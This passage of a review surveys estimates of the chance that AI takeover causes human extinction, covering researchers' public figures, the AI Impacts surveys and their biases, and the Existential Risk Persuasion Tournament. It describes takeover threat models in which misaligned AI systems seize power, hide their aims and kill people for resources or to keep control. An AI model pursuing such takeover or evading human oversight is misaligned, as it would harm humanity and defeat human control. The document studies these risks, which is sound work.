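He expects industrial growth to be a bigger danger than any wish to kill. Systems with all the power might expand industry so fast that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials, and if they cared nothing for people, everyone would die as a by-product. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a very slight preference for human survival might be enough to save them.

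Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight preference for keeping people alive, either because they care a little about people or because others who care, such as aliens they meet later, might reward them for it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight preference would fail to help, because the systems are impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to acting on it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the preference exists and is sufficient (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After allowing for stronger preferences and for systems that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth causes extinction and a further 10% chance that it kills a large share of humanity.

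Killing people might also help the systems gain or keep power, and a slight preference for human survival would not prevent that. Where industrial growth has not already caused extinction, Greenblatt expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance of extinction from systems that actively want people dead, perhaps because humans featured prominently in their training. Including extinction from industrial growth, the total chance of extinction is roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

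This conclusion depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85% probability that the systems care at least a little about people. A reader who replied to the notes put that probability at no more than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could make a system care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. With the reader's figure, a slight preference saves people in only about one case in ten, and extinction becomes the most likely result unless the systems hold back from industrial growth for some other reason.

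### Takeover, mass death and a spoiled future

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris wrote in a 2026 forum discussion that he put the probability of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying his 35% by Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover gives about 9% for a takeover within ten years that eventually leads to extinction. The probability of both takeover and extinction within ten years should be lower, because Greenblatt's 25% includes extinctions up to 300 years after takeover.

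Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, separated the outcomes in 2023. That spring he had told a podcast that he saw perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI systems taking over and leaving much of humanity dead, a remark that Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, turned into a headline. His written estimates, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out as a diagram, were more detailed:

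- He gave 22% to an AI takeover. Of this, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for later systems that those systems build.
- He gave 20% to the death of most humans within ten years of the arrival of AI that makes human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 points and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- He gave 46% to humanity irreversibly spoiling its future in the same ten years. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia.

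Christiano asked readers to treat his probabilities as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. He said that only one of them, the 15% probability that AI systems built by humans will take over, had much to do with his job.

Christiano has since become more alarmed about the near future. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and wrote that he expected humans to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". He gave no percentages until a lecture in November, which *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from a report in Gizmodo. He said the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as they could. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within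 a year misaligned AI would prevent his listeners from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from "collateral damage".

The 50% estimate is less of a change than it looks, because in 2023 he had already given about 50% to takeover if nobody tried to avoid it. The one-year figure is a more significant change. It is similar to his earlier 20% for mass death, but it covers the next twelve months instead of the decade after powerful AI arrives. It also covers a broader event, which might include a long breakdown of essential services even if hardly anyone died.

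### "P(doom)" and the statements of autumn 2026

People in the field call their personal estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains that some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Elon Musk puts his at about 20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what each speaker counts as doom and by when.

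The term reached the general public after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's post on the probability of that outcome: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." This estimate is unconditional, so it already includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence within the decade. Hubinger considered current models a low risk and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*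 notes that the estimate was his own and that Anthropic has not adopted it.

The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he too saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that 1% would be "very foolish", and that nobody really knew how to estimate it. He was agreeing to a number someone else had suggested. In October he gave 10–20% for extinction over the coming decades, in a Guardian interview covered by DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. The two answers are compatible, since a longer horizon allows a higher probability. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had objected that Hinton's number had no scientific or research basis. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and wanted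 to convey that the danger was serious, as one might by warning someone that a car had a 10% chance of rolling over.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher figure. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts it at "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he does not say when the deaths would happen. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports an earlier statement in which he explained that he had once settled on a range of 10% to 90% and could not narrow it, so he took the middle. His 50% therefore mostly reflects how little he thinks anyone knows, whereas Greenblatt reached his figures by adding up particular causes of death.

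The highest of the September figures came from Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI. He posted on X that human extinction in the next few years looked very likely unless governments regulated AI or the companies slowed down together. Asked for a percentage, he answered 70% within three years, and added that regulation and a slowdown were still quite possible. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that the 70% applies only without regulation or a slowdown. El Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI* includes that condition when describing the original post, but not when giving the number. If the 70% is conditional, and Williams thought there was a 50% chance of effective regulation or a slowdown and that either would remove the danger, his overall figure would be 35%.

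Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference in October that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026).

### The argument for near-certainty

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares, both of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, it will kill everyone. This claim is stronger than any of the figures above, but it is conditional on such an AI being built. Yudkowsky declines to express it as a percentage.

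IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the experts' premises: AI ability does not stop at the human level; developers train neural networks instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't look inside a system and read its plans; and the goals training was meant to produce may not be the ones that matter once the system can rewrite itself. If its goals leave no place for people, they are in the way, because they use resources, might resist, and could build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks why a system would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear.

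Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't claim to know how a misaligned superhuman AI would win. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay by a critic, compares their confidence that it would win to confidence that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human. A person can be sure of that result without predicting the moves.

The comparison is persuasive about who would win a conflict, but less so about what the winner would want. Extinction is nearly certain only if no system powerful enough to take over has even a slight reason to keep people alive, or if such a reason almost never affects what the system does. Greenblatt found this implausible, and a reply to Soares's post gave a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of causing billions of deaths. The critic's own probability that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone is 2.6%.

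### Reasons for very low figures

Some people put the risk far below 1%. David Thorstad, in his review of Carlsmith's report, estimated it at 0.00002%. A commenter understood public statements by Joshua Achiam, of OpenAI, to put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. The commenter asked whether Achiam thought that AI as good as top human experts would not exist by 2032, that it would exist but systems much smarter than people would not, that misalignment would never become so severe, or that a takeover would leave survivors. Each of these beliefs would support the low number, but only the last two concern what happens after someone deploys a superhuman system.

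Many sceptical arguments are about whether superhuman AI will arrive at all. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that existing programs can improve parts of themselves under human direction but are far from a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and gives no probability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend into recursive self-improvement. Even someone who accepts Klainerman's whole argument could agree with Yudkowsky about what a superhuman system would do.

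Other arguments for optimism concern the period after deployment. If AI improves gradually, misaligned systems could for a long time be too weak to take over and gain more by cooperating with people and with each other. Governments would then have time to regulate. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports two further reasons for optimism. People have dealt with earlier dangers, such as the Y2K computer bug, as they emerged, and even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Hinton responds to the second point that a system could cause chaos just by talking to people. Past successes are also less reassuring if a system can hide its aims, because people can't fix a problem they haven't noticed.

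### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table gives each statement with its event, condition and horizon. A dash means that the speaker stated none.

| Who and when | Event | Condition | Horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Extinction | Misaligned AI has taken over | 300 years after takeover | About 25% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover | – | 10 years | About 35% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | – | – | 22% |
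| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die, from any cause | – | 10 years after powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Future irreversibly spoiled | – | 10 years after powerful AI | 46% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Fastest possible development | – | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life for his listeners | – | 1 year | Maybe 20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | – | 10 years | Over 10% |
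| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | – | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Irving, October 2026 | AI kills everyone | – | – | About 50% |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% (reported) |
| Turner, October 2026 | AI kills everyone | – | 10 years | One in three |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | – | Near-certain |
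| Achiam, before 2025 | Misaligned AI kills everyone | – | By 2032 | About 0.0001% (reported) |

Sorting the table by its last column would give a misleading order. Shlegeris's 35% is over three times Hubinger's 10%, but it is for takeover, and Hubinger appears to think extinction is more likely than Shlegeris does. If Shlegeris accepts Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover, his probability of extinction through takeover is about 9%, and much of that may fall after the ten years are over.

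Some comparisons are still possible. If only a misaligned superhuman system could cause an event, the event is at least as likely given the deployment of such a system as it is overall. So if Irving has misaligned systems in mind, his 50% implies at least a 50% chance of extinction after deployment. Greenblatt's figures imply no more than about a 25% chance of extinction through takeover, because that is his estimate even if a takeover succeeds. The two therefore disagree about what follows deployment, regardless of how likely each thinks deployment is.

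### What one person's number can tell us

A personal estimate is most useful when it comes with reasons that others can examine. A reader who rejects Greenblatt's 85% can substitute another number and see what changes, but cannot do the same with Hinton's 10%.

One person's estimate, however well reasoned, can't show how common the view is. The statements from September 2026 are also not independent of one another. Hubinger was answering Coxon, and the BBC asked Hinton about the 10% figure because of what Anthropic's researchers had said, so four people who name similar figures in the same week may be responding to one post.

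Publicity also affects whose numbers we hear. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), a mathematician, describes a three-hour conversation he recorded with Yudkowsky in January 2025. The recording never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably because he took the risk much less seriously than Yudkowsky and offered only elementary arguments, though there were also problems with the sound. He also says that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years "is not an extreme position". A journalist who draws on those circles will collect different numbers from one who asks mathematicians.

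It is hard to say whether selection biases the published figures up or down overall. Alarming figures spread further, and the Los Angeles Times mentions a suspicion that large AI companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Other pressures push stated figures down. Coxon said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, and a commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* thought he had softened its tone because he was a director. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a similar complaint about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 published an estimate of 1–10% for a severe catastrophe within a century. The commenter, who had corresponded privately with researchers, believed most specialists would have said more than 10%.

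## Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

Most estimates in newspapers come from people who volunteered them or whom a journalist chose to call. A survey that puts the same questions to everyone in a defined group can show how common such views are in that group. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey of this kind in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People often cite it for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction, although the survey questions were worded somewhat differently.

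### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading venues in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, for which the researchers looked up everyone who had published the year before at any of five conferences or in one journal. They wrote to 20,066 addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% among working addresses. The invitation described the topic vaguely and did not mention risk. The researchers offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which people offered that amount replied much more often than those offered nothing.

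The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered only two of the six venues used in 2023, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round had 738 respondents. Widening the invitation could have made the rounds hard to compare, but where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at those two conferences had opinions very similar to everyone else's.

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. It also randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of a question, which makes the groups comparable. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

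### A question with five answers

One question goes to every respondent. It concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that it will exist at some point and divide 100% among five descriptions of its long-run effect on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the results from 2,704 people:

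| Overall long-run effect | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, for example human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means sum to 100% but the medians sum to only 75%, which can happen even if each respondent's probabilities sum to 100%. About two-thirds of respondents thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. But 38% of all respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

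The five descriptions are judgements of value, so they don't correspond to the five outcomes of deployment. A respondent might describe a catastrophe that killed a billion people as good on balance if centuries of prosperity followed it. A respondent could choose any of the five descriptions for a comfortable world run by AI systems that nobody can remove, depending on what they think of such a life.

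The question also specifies only that the machines exist, not whether their aims are the intended ones. Two researchers who both answer 5% could therefore disagree completely about what follows the deployment of a misaligned system, and the survey would not show it. David Wallace and the anonymous engineer disagreed in this way when they both gave 2% in their reviews of Carlsmith's report.

### Three direct questions

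Each respondent also gets one of three questions about a more specific outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version is about the probability that future AI advances will cause this outcome. The second specifies the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems, the closest of the three to misalignment. The third is the general version with a limit of 100 years. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others.

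| Version | 2022: mean, median (respondents) | 2023: mean, median (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control AI | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |

Grace and colleagues call these answers mostly consistent, and the medians stay within a narrow range. But in both years, respondents gave a higher mean and median probability to a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI than to one caused by AI advances in general. The first is one kind of the second, so it cannot be more likely. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 points, which would rarely happen by chance in groups of this size. Naming a specific cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as conditional and estimated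 how likely a catastrophe would be if people could not control AI.

The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century, or many of them gave about the same number without considering the time limit.

The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% on the five-way question, compared with 16.2% for extinction or lasting disempowerment on the general version. Only the five-way question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so its figure should be at least as high if only such machines could cause these outcomes. Some respondents may have feared less capable systems, or counted certain kinds of disempowerment as merely "bad". The format may matter too, because dividing 100% among five possibilities is different from estimating the probability of one.

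Answers to the two kinds of question also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general version rose by half a percentage point. A change in either mean from one survey to the next is therefore weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, double the previous figure, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean across all three versions was 18.2%. Of the 1,489 people who answered them, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

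The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises slightly above half. In 2023 that share was already between 41% and 51%, depending on the version of the question. The 2023 means for the three versions average 16.6% when weighted by the number of respondents, so the comparable mean rose by less than two points.

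The results came out in the same month that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his colleagues' estimates made headlines, but the respondents had answered 21 months earlier. Their answers were therefore not a reaction to that news, and they don't show what researchers thought by the time of publication.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

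*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the same figure, 10%, as the median answer from 241 language models that answered the general version.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

In November 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* that the typical researcher in the survey put the chance that AI "kills us all" at about 10% if people go on developing it. The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, so 10% is the median for the two together. A respondent who gave that answer might put extinction anywhere from zero to 10%. If she agreed with Ryan Greenblatt that about a quarter of AI takeovers would lead to extinction, and takeover was the only danger she had in mind, her probability of extinction would be 2.5%.

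Combining the outcomes lets people who consider a permanent loss of control as bad as extinction answer without deciding which is likelier. But it also means the survey cannot show how many researchers expect humans to survive a takeover.

Respondents can also interpret "disempowerment" in incompatible ways. Two researchers might both see a 5% chance of extinction, a 5% chance that AI systems seize power and keep people alive, and a 10% chance that people willingly hand over every important decision, live well, and can never take the decisions back. If only one of them considers the last case severe disempowerment, that researcher answers 20% and the other answers 10%. A dictatorship in which a few people use AI to control everyone else is also ambiguous, because most of humanity would have lost power, but to other humans rather than to machines. Some of the spread in the answers must come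 from differences like these, but readers can't tell how much from the published numbers.

### Do worried people answer more often?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey were biased towards alarm. They pointed to the questions' wording and to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy and other organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously. Another common objection is that people who reply may be more worried than those who don't.

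Katja Grace, who has led every round, answered these objections in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that funding for such work was easy to find, and that much of it went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that AI Impacts wanted to please its donors. People who already worry about extinction may still write questions differently from people who don't, but AI Impacts publishes all its questions, so readers can check them.

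The response rate is harder to dismiss as a problem, because when 85% of the people invited don't answer, their views could in principle put the true median almost anywhere. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. By that standard 15% is good and 10% is ordinary, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Any defence of the results therefore has to rest on indirect evidence about who didn't answer.

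About 95% of people who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so sceptics did not leave in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%, which is the answer now at the 45th percentile.

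It doesn't cover sceptics who never started the survey. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on it, though some could have recognised AI Impacts or remembered an earlier round. AI safety specialists probably do respond more often, as Grace accepts, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them had answered above the median, removing them would again put the new median close to the old 45th percentile.

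The most convincing check uses respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little". Worry about AI is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median on the direct questions was also 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed worriers produced the headline median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very high answers can raise. It also doesn't show that uninterested people who replied resemble uninterested people who ignored the email. People who think forecasting the distant future is worthless, for example, might have ignored it.

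Other differences between respondents and non-respondents biased the result in opposite directions. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only around a tenth of the people invited, so hearing from more of them would probably have lowered the result only slightly. People with first degrees from Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the result.

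All these checks use the 2023 answers. The 2024 round had a lower response rate and a higher median, and it needs its own checks before anyone can treat the rise as a change in the whole field's opinion.

### Groups chosen for their concern

Selection has a much clearer effect on other surveys. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security estimated the existential risk from AI. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so even the lowest matched the 2023 median among AI researchers.

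One commenter on the results explained that the summit is a small event the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for existential risk leaders. Another pointed out that people become AI safety leaders partly because they are very concerned about AI, so their average should be higher than that of experts in general. The second commenter added that this probably also affects their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, though to a lesser extent.

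People attending a public event about AI risk at Harvard University gave higher estimates than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, their mean answer to an adapted form of AI Impacts' general question was 50.5%, and the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the gap between the two groups partly to self-selection. It also mentions other differences, including the later date, an added parenthesis about AI being "unimpeded", and the use of answer bands, whereas AI Impacts let people write any number.

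The summit figure is worth keeping even though the attendees were selected for concern, because they have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else surveyed. But people who study a danger just as much and find it negligible tend to go into other work, so a summit of specialists will not include them. The figure therefore overstates how worried we should expect a well-informed person to be, by an amount nobody has measured.

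Researchers who build AI are also a self-selected group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner, and they might also expect it to turn out well, since people who think a technology will kill them are unlikely to make a career of it.

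### Smaller surveys in autumn 2026

Two surveys covered by the press in late 2026 asked for probabilities after the September controversy. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says they had all published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is somewhat below the 51% who answered 10% or more in AI Impacts' 2024 round, but that round asked a different group about a different event. With 103 people, random error alone could also shift the Cybernews share by nine or ten points in either direction.

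Cybernews also asked what long-run effect respondents expected. Nearly half expected a good one, and only 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. This is consistent with the first result, because a person can expect a good outcome and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe. When respondents chose the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named malicious use by people and 28.2% named economic and political effects, both ahead of misalignment. Much of the probability they gave to catastrophe may therefore come from dangers other than misalignment.

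The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others said too little was known to make an estimate. A median leaves out people who decline to answer. If a survey asks everyone for a number, some of them may write 5% or 10% because it sounds cautious.

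Some surveys give a different impression of AI researchers because they don't ask for probabilities of the worst outcomes. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers and answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. AI Impacts objects that the survey's response rate was 4%, but the finding would be compatible with researchers' probability estimates even if both samples were perfect. A researcher can believe there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI within her grandchildren's lifetimes and still worry more about disinformation, which she is sure is already happening. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial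 or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

The word "catastrophic" can also cover much smaller events. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if society carried on as usual. Their examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An event of either size would normally count as contained harm because it falls far short of killing 10% of humanity, so these percentages cannot be compared with the 10% from AI Impacts.

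### Which of the answers is right

The standard error of the 2023 mean on the general version was about 0.6 percentage points, so, leaving non-response aside, AI Impacts knows the average opinion of AI researchers to within a point or two. Individual answers varied widely. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, and at least a quarter answered 19% or more. Inviting another 20,000 people would measure this disagreement more precisely but would not help determine who is right.

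Averaging helps when people make independent mistakes, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Grace and colleagues mention this as a reason to take the group's answers seriously even though individual answers differ so much. But researchers in one field read the same papers and follow the same news. If they share a mistaken idea about how easily people could shut down a misaligned system, the average will include that mistake no matter how many of them answer.

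Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that experts in other subjects have often forecast badly. In 2023, the respondents' combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet the dates were still 56 years apart in the 2024 round. If changing a noun can move a forecast by decades, the wording of a question about extinction might matter just as much. They also cite an experiment in which example odds changed the public's estimates of AI risk by a factor of nearly a million.

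Grace replies that policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need closer study. She also argues that the survey can show whether AI researchers worry about extinction, even if they are poor forecasters. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI worried about it, which would have been a good reason for the public not to worry either. The survey shows that this claim was false.

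## Tournaments and expert panels

People who answer AI Impacts' survey give a number once and never have to defend it. To get more considered estimates, other researchers have paid forecasters to persuade one another, paired people worried about AI with sceptics, questioned the same panel repeatedly, and shown experts their colleagues' anonymous reasons before asking them to answer again.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

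The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Over four stages, they wrote forecasts with their reasons and revised both in discussion with a team. FRI offered money for persuasive reasons and accurate short-range forecasts. On the long-range questions, it rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

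Two of the questions concerned disasters caused by AI. Hadshar gives the median answers:

| Event caused by AI | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| World population falls below 5,000 | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
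| World population falls below 5,000 | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts give higher probabilities than the superforecasters for every date, but the ratio between them shrinks for later dates. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, the experts' median is 35 times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 7 for 2050 and to less than 6 for 2100.

Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. These shares are rough, because a ratio of medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' ratios. They suggest that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would kill on a huge scale than about whether it would then kill nearly everyone.

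Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of the chance they gave AI. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the tournament on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that participants may have rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Some teams doubted that an AI would do this, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and that it would gain little from spending resources on killing them. Others replied that an AI might have many weapons to choose from, including engineered diseases, and would need to succeed only once. Some teams also thought people would consider it too risky to give AI control of critical systems, while others thought the gains in efficiency would be too large to resist.

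The figures get quoted carelessly. For instance, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites 3% as the tournament forecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters, who outnumbered the experts, gave an estimate about one-eighth as high.

Both questions cover any disaster caused by AI, including deliberate misuse, and neither is conditional on anyone building a superhuman system. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when FRI later told them to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. But the new question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not require AI to be the cause. The superforecasters had already given 1% to extinction by 2100 from all causes, so some of the apparent rise may come from the wording. When FRI moved the deadline to 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled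 to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%.

### Why so few minds changed

The two sides had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but neither moved much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they looked for evidence that supported their existing views when events were unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The difference between the forecasts could also arise without this bias, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. It is harder to explain without bias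 why they misjudged the other participants, since they could read those participants' reasons.

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, blamed the format. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says the organisers spread the debate over 59 questions and asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to debate when AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass the human level. He says many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback in a team of about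 a dozen people, most of them using anonymous usernames.

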